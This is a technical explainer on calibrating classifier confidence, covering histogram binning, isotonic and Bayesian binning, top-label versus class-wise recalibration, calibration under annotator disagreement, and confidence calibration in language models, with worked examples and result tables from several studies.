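Histogram binning replaces a network's confidence in a prediction with the share of correct predictions among calibration examples that had similar confidences. Unlike scaling methods, it doesn't assume that a particular kind of curve links the network's logits to the right probabilities. An engineer can bin all predictions together or separately for each predicted class, and only the separate version is meant to achieve top-label calibration.

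### Ten predictions in two bins

We can use the ten predictions from the earlier example as a calibration set. Their confidences ranged from 0.55 to 0.96, and the ones at 0.58, 0.68 and 0.93 were wrong. Histogram binning sorts the predictions by confidence, divides them into bins with the same number of predictions, and records the fraction that are correct in each bin.

| Confidences in the bin | Correct | New confidence |
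|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.74 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| 0.78 to 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |

A new prediction with a confidence of 0.95 now gets 0.80, and so does one with a confidence of 0.79. More bins would separate such predictions, but each frequency would be calculated from fewer examples. Five bins of two examples each would give 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, so the most confident predictions would get the lowest value.

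Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data, with the constraint that the new confidence never falls as the old one rises. It starts with every prediction in its own bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the one with higher confidence has a lower fraction of correct predictions. For the ten predictions, this gives 0.5 to the lowest four, 0.8 to the next five and 1.0 to the highest. That last value depends on a single correct prediction. If a new prediction in the top bin is wrong, its log loss is infinite.

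Bayesian binning averages the results of many sets of bins instead of choosing one, giving more weight to those that make the calibration data more probable. Suppose the only candidates are the two bins in the table and a single bin holding all ten predictions, where the frequency is 0.7. If every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, the observed outcomes have a probability of 1/1,320 with one bin and 1/1,800 with two. The weights are therefore 58% and 42%, and the new confidences are 0.66 for the lower five predictions and 0.74 for the upper five.

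### One binning for every class

All three methods were designed for yes/no problems. To use them on networks with many classes, Guo and colleagues followed Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) and set up a separate yes/no problem for each class. For wolves, the problem is whether a photograph shows a wolf, and the score is the network's probability for "wolf". A new photograph gets one frequency from each class's bins. The class with the highest frequency becomes the new predicted class, and its confidence is that frequency divided by the sum of all the frequencies.

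The new predicted class can differ from the old one, and with many classes the new predictions are often less accurate. The table shows the test error in five of Guo et al.'s experiments.

| Dataset and network | Calibration images per class | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Bayesian binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 500 | 6.21% | 6.45% | 6.36% | 6.25% |
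| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 50 | 27.83% | 34.78% | 28.41% | 28.56% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 25 | 22.57% | 48.32% | 23.20% | 47.58% |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 21 | 14.28% | 16.24% | 14.90% | 19.25% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 14 | 22.54% | 55.02% | 23.37% | 37.76% |

Binning each class separately can ruin an ImageNet classifier's predictions. Suppose each class has ten bins with equal numbers of images. With 25,000 calibration images, the top bin for "wolf" contains the 2,500 images with the highest wolf probabilities, but only about 25 of the calibration images show wolves. The frequency of wolves in that bin therefore can't be much above 25/2,500, or 0.01. A new image with a wolf probability of 0.90 gets a calibrated probability of about 0.01. If its dog probability is 0.05, that is probably enough to put it in the top bin for "dog" too, where it also gets about 0.01. The prediction then depends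 on whether the calibration set happened to contain more wolves or more dogs. On average, an image falls in the top bin for 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Berta and colleagues measured this effect in *CalArena*. With ten equal-size bins for each class, the accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers fell by an average of 74 percentage points. With ten equal-width bins it fell by only 6, because the top bin holds only images with a wolf probability above 0.9, and most of those show wolves. With isotonic regression, which can also give a few images with a high wolf probability their own bin, accuracy fell by 1 point.

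A different weakness of equal-width bins is that some contain hardly any images. If the only calibration image with a wolf probability between 0.5 and 0.6 showed a dog, every new image in that range would be given a wolf probability of zero. The DenseNet's 26-point loss in Guo et al.'s experiment lies between the two averages in *CalArena*.

The damage did not show in the DenseNet's ECE, which improved from 6.28% to 4.52% even though the network's error more than doubled and its log loss rose from 0.93 to 1.47.

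### Four procedures on the same photographs

Gupta and Ramdas attribute these failures to how binning was applied, not to binning itself. They point out that confidence, top-label and class-wise calibration each consist of conditions on yes/no forecasts. To achieve one of these types of calibration, a practitioner should therefore recalibrate exactly the yes/no forecasts it involves, using the calibration set as a tester would use a test set.

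Suppose a calibration set has 200 photographs of two kinds.

| Photographs | Network's probabilities (dog, wolf, fox) | Dogs | Wolves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of kind A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 of kind B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

If each distinct probability has its own bin, the four procedures give these results.

| Procedure | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | dog, 0.60 | wolf, 0.60 |
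| Separate for each predicted class | dog, 0.40 | wolf, 0.80 |
| Class-wise | dog 0.40, wolf 0.60, fox 0.10 | dog 0.00, wolf 0.80, fox 0.10 |
| Class-wise, then normalized | dog 0.36, wolf 0.55, fox 0.09 | dog 0.00, wolf 0.89, fox 0.11 |

The pooled procedure measures how often the predictions were right, regardless of class. They were right for 40 dogs and 80 wolves out of 200 photographs, or 60%, so the procedure leaves both errors unchanged. The separate procedure measures this for each predicted class and corrects both errors. It never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same, and the prediction for kind A is still "dog" although 60% of those photographs show wolves.

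The class-wise procedure estimates a probability for every class for every photograph. Each probability is calibrated, including the 0.10 for "fox", since 20 of the 200 photographs show foxes. But the probabilities add up to 1.1 for kind A and 0.9 for kind B. Normalizing them to add up to one spoils the calibration. The probability of "wolf" becomes 0.55 for kind A, where the true rate is 0.60, and 0.89 for kind B, where it is 0.80. Guo and colleagues used this procedure, including the normalization. In this example, it improves the predicted class for kind A by changing it from "dog" to "wolf".

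The procedures also differ in how much data they use to estimate each frequency. The separate procedure uses each photograph only for the class the network predicted, so it divides the calibration set among the classes. The class-wise procedure uses all 200 photographs for every class.

Any recalibration method for yes/no forecasts can replace binning. The *Theoretical Description* in the documentation for MAPIE, a Python library, suggests Platt scaling or isotonic regression when each predicted class is recalibrated separately.

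### Top-label histogram binning

Gupta and Ramdas call histogram binning done separately for each predicted class "top-label histogram binning". This method fixes the number of examples in each bin instead of the number of bins.

1. Group the calibration examples by predicted class.
2. Choose a bin size k, such as 50. If the network predicted a class n times, give that class n/k bins, rounded down, with about the same number of examples in each.
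3. Record the fraction of correct predictions in every bin.
4. For a new input, keep the predicted class, find the bin of that class that contains the confidence, and report its fraction.

They prove that the expected TL-ECE of the result is at most

√(1/(2k)),

plus a negligible amount from a device that prevents two bins from having exactly the same value. For k = 50 the bound is 0.1. "Expected" means averaged over the calibration sets that might have been drawn. The bound holds for any network and any kind of data, as long as the examples are independent, new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and the network predicted every class at least k times.

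The bound comes from the sampling noise within a bin. This noise has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/k), where a is the true accuracy. The standard deviation is largest at a = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2√k), or 0.071 for k = 50, and the average distance from the true accuracy can't exceed it. The stated bound is looser because it must also cover tiny bins, which lose a large share of their data when the method discards the example on the bin's edge.

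The bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for a network that is already fairly well calibrated. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 described earlier had a measured TL-ECE of 0.025 before any adjustment. Guaranteeing 0.025 would take 800 examples in each bin, but the CIFAR-10 calibration set has only about 500 for each predicted class.

Gupta and Ramdas also bound the error in every bin of every class at once, which matters to a patient whose diagnosis falls in a rare bin. With 5,000 calibration examples and k = 50, their formula gives at least a 90% chance that every reported confidence is within 0.28 of the true accuracy. With k = 150, the margin falls to 0.15. They recommend a k between 50 and 150.

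None of these bounds prevents a loss of refinement. Putting all the predictions of a class in one bin would give the tightest bound, but every "dog" prediction would then have the same confidence.

### Using the calibration set twice

The calculation above treats the outcomes in a bin as independent draws, but the same examples also determined the bin's edges. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved a guarantee for bins fixed in advance, but the guarantee is weak if a bin holds few examples. To get bins with similar numbers of examples, they split the calibration set, using one part to place the edges and the other to estimate the frequencies.

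Splitting the sample wastes data. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) calculated that with ten bins, the older guarantee needed about 17,500 examples to keep the error within 0.1 for 90% of predictions. In an experiment on credit defaults with 1,000 calibration examples, about 63% of the split version's predictions were within 0.05 of the observed frequency, compared with about 79% for the version that used all the data twice.

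They then proved that the double use is harmless. Suppose we draw 101 confidences at random and learn that the median is 0.83. The 50 values below the median are distributed exactly like 50 fresh draws from the confidences below 0.83, and they are independent of the 50 values above it. The same holds between any two edges. The edges depend only on the confidences and not on which predictions were right, so the outcomes in a bin behave like new data from that range. Without the split, about 1,500 examples are enough for the guarantee that had required 17,500.

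### Why smooth curves have no such guarantee

The 2020 paper also proved, and Gupta and Ramdas restate, that a recalibration method's error can shrink towards zero with more data for every distribution only if the method produces a discrete set of values. Temperature scaling and the other smooth methods don't meet this condition.

Accuracy might change between confidences too close together for any data set to separate, which makes calibration error hard to correct as well as to measure. Suppose accuracy is 0.2 at a confidence of 0.8000 and 1.0 at 0.8001. A smooth, steadily rising curve gives these two confidences two new values, and both will be wrong. Binning gives all the confidences in a bin a single value, which only has to match their average accuracy, and a calibration set can estimate that average.

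If accuracy changes gradually with confidence, as it probably does in real networks, a smooth curve can fit the relationship well, usually with fewer examples than binning needs. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all data, but it doesn't imply that scaling does badly on ordinary data.

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues proposed a compromise called scaling-binning. It first fits a smooth curve, then groups the curve's outputs into bins and reports the average output in each. Gupta and Ramdas object that the method's guarantee depends on how well the curve fits, and that for some distributions no one-to-one curve fits.

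### Better on ten classes, worse on a hundred

Gupta and Ramdas tested top-label binning on the four network designs whose TL-ECE they had measured on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used 5,000 images for calibration and 10,000 for testing. In these results for ResNet-50, "worst" is the largest gap for any combination of predicted class and bin.

| Method | CIFAR-10, TL-ECE | CIFAR-10, worst | CIFAR-100, TL-ECE | CIFAR-100, worst |
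|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.025 | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.436 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.305 | 0.114 | 0.300 |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.773 | 0.113 | 0.251 |
| Normalized binning | 0.018 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.397 |
| Top-label binning | 0.020 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.291 |

On CIFAR-10, top-label binning cut the worst gap by two thirds, and the other three networks also ended up below 0.1. Part of this improvement comes from how the gap is measured. For the unadjusted network and the scaling methods, the test used equal-width bins, so the worst gap may come from a bin with only one or two images. Top-label binning spreads the test images fairly evenly, about 67 per combination of class and bin, so chance has much less effect on its worst gap. The five rows of the table differ by at most 0.007 in TL-ECE.

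On CIFAR-100, top-label binning gave a higher TL-ECE than no adjustment for all four networks. To make the methods easier to compare, Gupta and Ramdas gave every predicted class 15 bins instead of following their own advice about k. The 5,000 calibration images provide about 50 for each of the 100 classes, or about three per bin, and one class had only 31. With three images, a bin's measured accuracy can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true accuracy is 0.8, the expected error of that measurement is 0.20, compared with 0.06 on CIFAR-10, where each bin had about 33 images.

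Following the advice with k = 50 would have given a typical CIFAR-100 class a single bin. If the network's predictions of that class were right 75% of the time, the expected error in their confidence would have been only about 0.05, but every prediction of the class would have had the same confidence. Fifty examples are too few to produce confidences that are both accurate and informative, at least with binning.

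Normalized binning had the lowest TL-ECE on CIFAR-100, probably because it uses all 5,000 images for every class and puts 333 in each bin. But it can change the predicted class, so its score is for a different set of predictions. Gupta and Ramdas compare the methods only by calibration error, which doesn't measure whether accuracy fell. When Guo et al. used the same kind of method on CIFAR-100, the ResNet-110's classification error rose by seven percentage points.

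### Class-wise binning without the normalization

Gupta and Ramdas found that leaving out the normalization improved class-wise calibration. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the average class-wise error was 0.0046 before recalibration, 0.0050 after normalized binning and 0.0028 after class-wise binning. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 0.0022, 0.0023 and 0.0016. Class-wise binning had the lowest or joint-lowest error on all eight combinations of network and dataset.

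But the CIFAR-100 figure does not reflect a severe loss of refinement. The calibration set contains about 50 images of each class and each bin holds 333, so at most about 15% of the images in the top bin for "wolf" can show wolves. If the network gave a photograph a wolf probability of 0.98, binning reduces it to 0.15 or less. The new probability is calibrated, because about 15% of the photographs in that bin show wolves, but a user could never learn from it that a photograph probably shows a wolf. Each bin should therefore hold no more images than the calibration set contains of that class. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images per class, the top bin can consist almost entirely of images of its class.

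Class-wise binning has a guarantee of the same form, √(1/(2k)) for the average class-wise error, but it is of little use when there are many classes. With 333 examples per bin, the guarantee is 0.039, almost twice the ceiling of 0.02 derived earlier for networks with 100 classes.

### Rare types of forest

Fixing the bin size makes more difference when some classes are much rarer than others. Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated their random forest for the COVTYPE-7 dataset, which classifies forest cover into seven types and is right about 95% of the time. The most common type is roughly 100 times as common as the rarest. The calibration set had 40,671 examples, but the model had predicted the rarest type for only 183 of them.

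With k = 100, the method used 403 bins in total and only one for the rarest type. After recalibration, the three rarest types no longer stood out, and the error was low and fairly even across all seven. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the original error, calling the forest underconfident in one appendix and overconfident in another.)

They then gave every type 50 bins, which left fewer than four examples in each bin for the rarest type. The error rose for the rare types and fell slightly for the two most common, whose bins had become larger.

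### Binning in nearly 2,000 experiments

Gupta and Ramdas judge methods by calibration error. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues instead rank them by how much they lower the Brier score on test data. Recalibration can't improve refinement, because it uses only the model's output and can't recover distinctions that the output lacks, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. Merging predictions that should have stayed apart raises the score.

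Binning ranks very differently on the two criteria. The table shows each method's average improvement on 832 two-class problems with tabular data and its rank among 20 entries, one of which is no adjustment.

| Method | Improvement in ECE | Rank | Improvement in Brier score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, equal-size bins | 2.44 points | 1 | −0.0044 | 20 |
| Bayesian binning | 2.42 points | 2 | 0.0010 | 15 |
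| Histogram binning, equal-width bins | 2.13 points | 4 | 0.0008 | 16 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.81 points | 5 | 0.0023 | 12 |
| Centered isotonic regression | 1.10 points | 10 | 0.0030 | 5 |
| Quadratic scaling | 0.92 points | 13 | 0.0036 | 1 |

Equal-size binning ranked first by ECE and last by Brier score. It adjusts the average prediction in each of ten bins to match the observed frequency. ECE measures almost exactly that match, but not the loss of differences between predictions within a bin. If a bin merges two equally large groups with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9, reporting 0.8 for both is calibrated but adds 0.01 to the average squared error, which is more than any method in the table reduced it.

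Centered isotonic regression differs from ordinary isotonic regression only in joining the centres of the steps with straight lines, so predictions on the same step keep different values. It did better than the ordinary method by Brier score and worse by ECE. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt's method and is smooth throughout. The differences are small compared with the variation between datasets, and even for quadratic scaling the 95% confidence interval for the average improvement includes zero. But smooth methods also tended to do better in the other benchmarks.

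Isotonic regression did better on images. In 20 experiments with several classes, it lowered the Brier score by 0.042 on average, about as much as temperature scaling (0.041) but less than structured matrix scaling (0.052). However, it raised log loss by 0.12, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.54. This is probably because isotonic regression assigns some probabilities of 0 or 1 based on only a few examples.

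Equal-size binning on ImageNet is the clearest case of ECE making a method look better than it is. It lowered ECE by 2.8 points but also lowered accuracy by 74 points. Normalization divides each score by a sum that includes, on average, about 100 similar scores, so confidence probably fell sharply along with accuracy and the gap between them stayed small.

These results don't settle which method is best for top-label calibration. For problems with more than two classes, *CalArena* tests binning only in the normalized form that Gupta and Ramdas criticize, and always with about ten bins per class. The Brier score also covers the whole probability vector, so the benchmark measures progress towards full calibration. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings could change for a weaker notion of calibration.

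The two-class results are more informative, because top-label and full calibration are the same when there are two classes, and in those results smooth methods did better than binning. The separate procedure also solves a yes/no problem for each predicted class, so a smooth method might well do better than binning there too, but neither paper tested that combination.

### How many calibration examples are enough

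Gupta and Ramdas expect binning to be competitive when there are at least 200 calibration examples for each predicted class and at least 20 per bin. If the classes are equally common, that means at least 2,000 examples in total for ten classes, 20,000 for 100 and 200,000 for 1,000. By this standard, the CIFAR-10 calibration set is large enough, but the CIFAR-100 set is a quarter of the required size, and the 25,000 images that Guo and colleagues used for ImageNet are an eighth. Small samples may also explain why binning did worst in Kull and colleagues' comparison on 21 other datasets, most of which had fewer than 5,000 examples in total.

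With a few classes and several hundred examples of each, it is practical to recalibrate each predicted class separately, which corrects errors that a single temperature can't. Binning suits an engineer who needs a guarantee that holds however the data are distributed. For someone who mainly wants the most informative confidences, a smooth curve for each class is the better method to try first.

About 50 examples per class are far too few for 15 bins, but may be enough to fit a curve with two parameters. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that Platt scaling did well with little data and that isotonic regression did better with more. With 25 or fewer examples per class, the options are to pool all the classes or to use a method such as vector scaling, with penalties that keep the classes' parameters similar unless there is clear evidence that they differ. If only some classes are rare,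 they can have one bin each while the common ones have many.

An engineer can also choose between the pooled and separate versions by fitting both on four fifths of the calibration set and comparing them on the remaining fifth. The measure to compare is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which can be calculated without bins. The comparison is fair because neither version changes the predicted class.

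## When there is no single right label or no fixed list of classes

Every measurement so far has compared a prediction with one correct label. But experts often disagree about the label, and a language model answering an open question has no fixed list of classes to choose from. To test calibration in these cases, researchers first have to decide what counts as a correct prediction.

### Seven experts out of ten

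Suppose ten dermatologists examine 100 photographs of moles, and for every photograph seven say "malignant" and three say "benign". Most datasets keep only the majority label, which here is always "malignant". Against these labels, a network that predicts "malignant" with a confidence of 0.99 for every photograph looks almost perfectly calibrated. But a dermatologist chosen at random from the ten has only a 70% chance of agreeing with the network, so its confidence is 29 percentage points too high as a prediction of that dermatologist's diagnosis.

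Recalibrating on the majority labels would push the confidence even closer to 1, because the calibration set would contain no mistakes. If each photograph were instead labeled by one dermatologist chosen at random, about 70 labels would be "malignant" and 30 "benign", and log loss would be lowest at a confidence of about 0.70.

Neither target measures how often the moles are cancerous. If biopsies found cancer in 90 of the 100 moles, the right confidence for a patient who wants to know whether she has cancer would be 0.90. The share of annotators who choose a label is a better target when the right answer depends only on human judgement, as when readers decide whether one sentence implies another.

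### Recalibrating on majority votes

Two 2026 studies measured the effect of recalibrating on majority labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues began with artificial data in three clusters. Points in the outer clusters always have the same label, while points in the middle cluster have one label 70% of the time and a different label 30% of the time. The researchers trained a small network on the majority labels and then recalibrated it on them too.

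| Method | ECE against the majority label | ECE against a randomly drawn label |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods improved the score that researchers usually report but worsened the ECE against a randomly drawn label. If the clusters are equally large, a network that is always certain of the majority label has an ECE of 10% on this second measure. The recalibrated networks came close to that.

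Tao and colleagues then tested two networks on each of four datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test photograph. ChaosNLI has 100 people's judgements of whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, contain skin images with simulated annotators' labels, which were drawn from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the diagnosis, not on how difficult the image is.

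They fitted each recalibration method to the majority labels and, separately, to the annotators' labels. The table gives the ECE against a randomly drawn annotator's label for one network per dataset. Matrix scaling here has penalties on its parameters.

| Dataset and network | No adjustment | Temperature, majority | Matrix, majority | Temperature, annotators | Matrix, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
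| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 4.46% | 1.51% | 1.25% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 11.55% | 3.22% | 2.57% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87% | 18.72% | 20.03% | 9.76% | 8.35% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56% | 22.25% | 23.02% | 5.13% | 3.94% |

The choice of labels mattered far more than the choice of method. With majority labels, matrix scaling had a higher ECE than temperature scaling in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network, but with annotators' labels it had a lower ECE in all eight. A likely reason is that temperature scaling applies a single temperature to every example. The network's mistakes push that temperature up, which also lowers its confidence on examples where annotators disagree. Matrix scaling can fit the majority labels more closely, so it lowers confidence on those examples less.

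The disadvantage of matrix scaling, the flexible method, is smaller than Tao and colleagues suggest. When fitted to majority labels, it had a better Brier score than temperature scaling in five of the eight combinations in their results, although they write that it was consistently worse by both ECE and Brier score. Matrix scaling can improve the probabilities of the classes that the network did not pick, which ECE does not measure.

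Engineers can avoid the problem without many annotators per example. When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to one randomly drawn annotation per example, ECE stayed within 0.6 points of what they got using all the annotations. A random annotation has the same expected log loss as the full set, so the differences average out over the calibration set. A hospital that can afford 1,000 expert opinions should therefore probably collect one on each of 1,000 images rather than ten on each of 100.

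Majority labels alone can't show how much the experts disagreed, because a ten-to-none vote and a six-to-four vote produce the same label. Tao and colleagues also propose a method for when only majority labels are available, which estimates the disagreement from the network's own uncertainty. If the network gives the majority label an average probability of 0.80, the method spreads the other 0.20 over all the classes, then fits a temperature to these smoothed labels. This lowered ECE by 9 to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. It helped least with a Vision Transformer on ISIC 2019, because the network's uncertainty was much greater than the disagreement among the annotators.

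Errors can still cancel out when calibration is measured against annotators' labels. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.85 on two equally common kinds of photograph, and all ten experts agree with its label on the first kind but only seven do on the second. A random expert then agrees with the network 85% of the time, so the ECE is 0, although the confidence is 15 points off for every photograph. On CIFAR-10H, fitting the ResNet-50's temperature to annotators' labels cut ECE from 4.29% to 1.51% but lowered the Brier score only from 0.112 to 0.110. Most of the difference between the network's probabilities and the annotators' votes evidently varied from photograph to photograph, which a single temperature can't correct.

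### How much the majority labels cost

Dogah, in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much majority labels worsen the Brier score. The nine cases were three ResNets on CIFAR-10H and three small language networks on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary labels on a validation set and another to the annotators' votes on half of the test set, then compared the two on the other half.

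The temperature from ordinary labels did worse in all nine cases, by 0.002 to 0.003 on photographs and by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentences. This was almost certain to happen, because Dogah chose the temperature from annotators' votes to minimise the same score on the same kind of data. The size of the gap is more informative, but disagreement may not explain all of it. The three largest gaps come from one part of ChaosNLI, where the temperature from ordinary labels gave an ECE of 15 to 24%, apparently even against the majority label, while the temperature from annotators' votes gave only 4 to 5%. The temperature from ordinary labels should have matched the majority labels well if the validation and test sentences had been alike, so part of the gap is probably due to distribution shift. Tao and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they used the same calibration examples for both fits.

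Dogah also tested isotonic regression, whose gaps on sentences were somewhat larger than those for temperature scaling. Each gap compares a method only with the same method fitted to annotators' votes, so the larger gaps don't show that isotonic regression gave worse probabilities.

### Three kinds of confidence in a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers have applied the 2017 definition to three quantities computed from such models.

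| Quantity | What plays the part of the class | Confidence | What pooling can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of answer letters | The letter, such as A, B, C or D | The highest of these probabilities | A bias towards one letter, or opposite errors in different subjects |
| Shares of answers with the same meaning | A group of equivalent answers | The largest group's share | Opposite errors on easy and hard questions |
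| Stated confidence | Nothing except "right" or "wrong" | The number or phrase that the model writes | Opposite errors on different types of question |

Multiple-choice questions have a fixed list of classes, so top-label calibration is possible, but it is less useful than for photographs. Checking each predicted letter separately would show whether the model is overconfident when it picks A. It would not show that a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about medicine, because A means something different in every question. Few open questions share an answer, so there is rarely enough data to check each answer separately. It is better to split the data by the subject or type of question. The user knows the subject or type, so the earlier argument for conditioning on what the user learns applies here too.

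### Answer letters

Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns the probability of each next token, from semantic calibration, which concerns answers to questions. In multiple choice, the answer is a letter, which is usually one token, so next-token calibration covers the whole answer.

In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used medical exam questions to test models that had gone through post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit its users. They measured the ECE of the models' letter probabilities and, with a different prompt, the ECE of their stated confidence.

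| Model | ECE of letter probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 37.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 50.4% | 53.6% |

For Mistral the two differ by almost 16 points, so a measurement of one kind of confidence can't stand in for the other.

Base models, which have had no post-training, were generally better calibrated. Luo and colleagues use this to recalibrate post-trained models without needing the correct answers. They choose the temperature that brings a model's letter probabilities closest to those of its base model. However, the two models often give the highest probability to different letters. No temperature can change which letter is most probable, so these questions push the temperature up and flatten all the probabilities. An earlier method left such questions out. Luo and colleagues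 keep them but give more weight to those where the post-trained model's answer is also plausible according to the base model and other base models. On the medical questions, their average ECE was 5.07%, compared with 6.65% for the earlier method.

### Answers grouped by meaning

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different sequences of tokens but the same answer. To measure semantic calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to each question and group those with the same meaning. For mathematics they mostly compare the final answers as text, and for other questions they use a second language model. If 35 of 50 responses to a question about Australia's capital mean "Canberra", 12 mean "Sydney" and 3 mean "Melbourne", the predicted class is "Canberra" and the confidence is 0.70. A model is semantically calibrated if the predicted class is correct for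 70% of the questions where the confidence is 0.70, and likewise for every other confidence level.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a model trained only to predict tokens would be calibrated about meanings by extending the earlier argument that a miscalibrated model could lower its log loss by adjusting its probabilities. If the largest group's share is too high, the model could make every response in that group a little less likely. But the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making this adjustment with the first token. It therefore needs some internal estimate, before it has written anything, of how likely it is to end up answering "Canberra".

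They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss, and that the adjustments are simple to compute for a model that can predict its own answers. They assume, but do not prove, that training finds the simple adjustments. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models post-trained with other losses, or for chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and often can't predict the answer in advance.

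More than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions largely supported this. The base models that were well calibrated when they answered directly became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated, as the theory implies.

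The underconfidence depends on what counts as the model's answer. On school mathematics, the largest group was right on nearly every question, even when its share was well below 100%. If the share is 0.70 and the group is always right, a confidence of 0.70 is far too low for the group's answer but correct for a single response drawn at random, which is all most users see. As with the dermatologists, the majority answer and a randomly chosen one need different confidences.

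Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the set of school mathematics problems and overconfident on the set of harder, mostly competition-level ones. Suppose such a model has a confidence of 0.80 on equal numbers of school and competition problems, and gets 95% of the school problems and 65% of the competition problems right. Its pooled ECE is 0, but for a student preparing for a competition, its confidence would be 15 percentage points too high.

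### Stated confidence in 15 models

A user can ask any model how confident it is, without needing its probabilities or many sampled responses. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each model had to give the letter of its answer and the probability that it was right, as a whole number from 0 to 100. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

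The main score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. The last column below gives the score each participant would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Score | Score for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
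| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 6.7% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The score reflects more than calibration, so Opus and Gemini Pro could tie for different reasons. Gemini Pro was right more often, while Opus's confidences separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating the same confidence every time.

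The lowest ECEs can't be used to rank the models, because with 200 questions, ten bins and an error rate of 24%, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an expected ECE of up to 7.6%. Flash-Lite's ECE of 34.4% is far too large to be due to chance.

The questions came in four types, with 50 of each, and calibration differed between them.

- Mathematics questions required several steps of exact calculation. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on these, but Flash-Lite was neither.
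- Spatial questions asked what would happen to objects in a described scene. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident.
- Word-lookup questions asked for a particular word from a well-known text. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident here too.
- "Unknowable" questions asked about facts such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The strongest models tended to state 25%, the figure for a pure guess, but were right much more often than that.

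Flash-Lite's slight underconfidence on the unknowable questions would partly offset its overconfidence elsewhere in an overall average. Opus was underconfident on all four types. The models' success on "unknowable" questions suggests that the options or general knowledge gave them some clues, so a stated 25% was too cautious. (The volunteer's results are inconsistent, since the accuracies reported for the four types average 66%, not 70.5%.)

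### 98% confident and 82% right

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to an analyst's job. Six models searched folders of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in one condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in the other. The models had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

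In the first condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. With the irrelevant documents added, its answers at 90% or above had an average confidence of 98.4% and were right 81.4% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more. In the first condition, its answers at 90% or above had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time. Its 20 answers between 80% and 89% had an average confidence of 86.2% but were right only 65% of the time, which is a larger gap but based on much less data.

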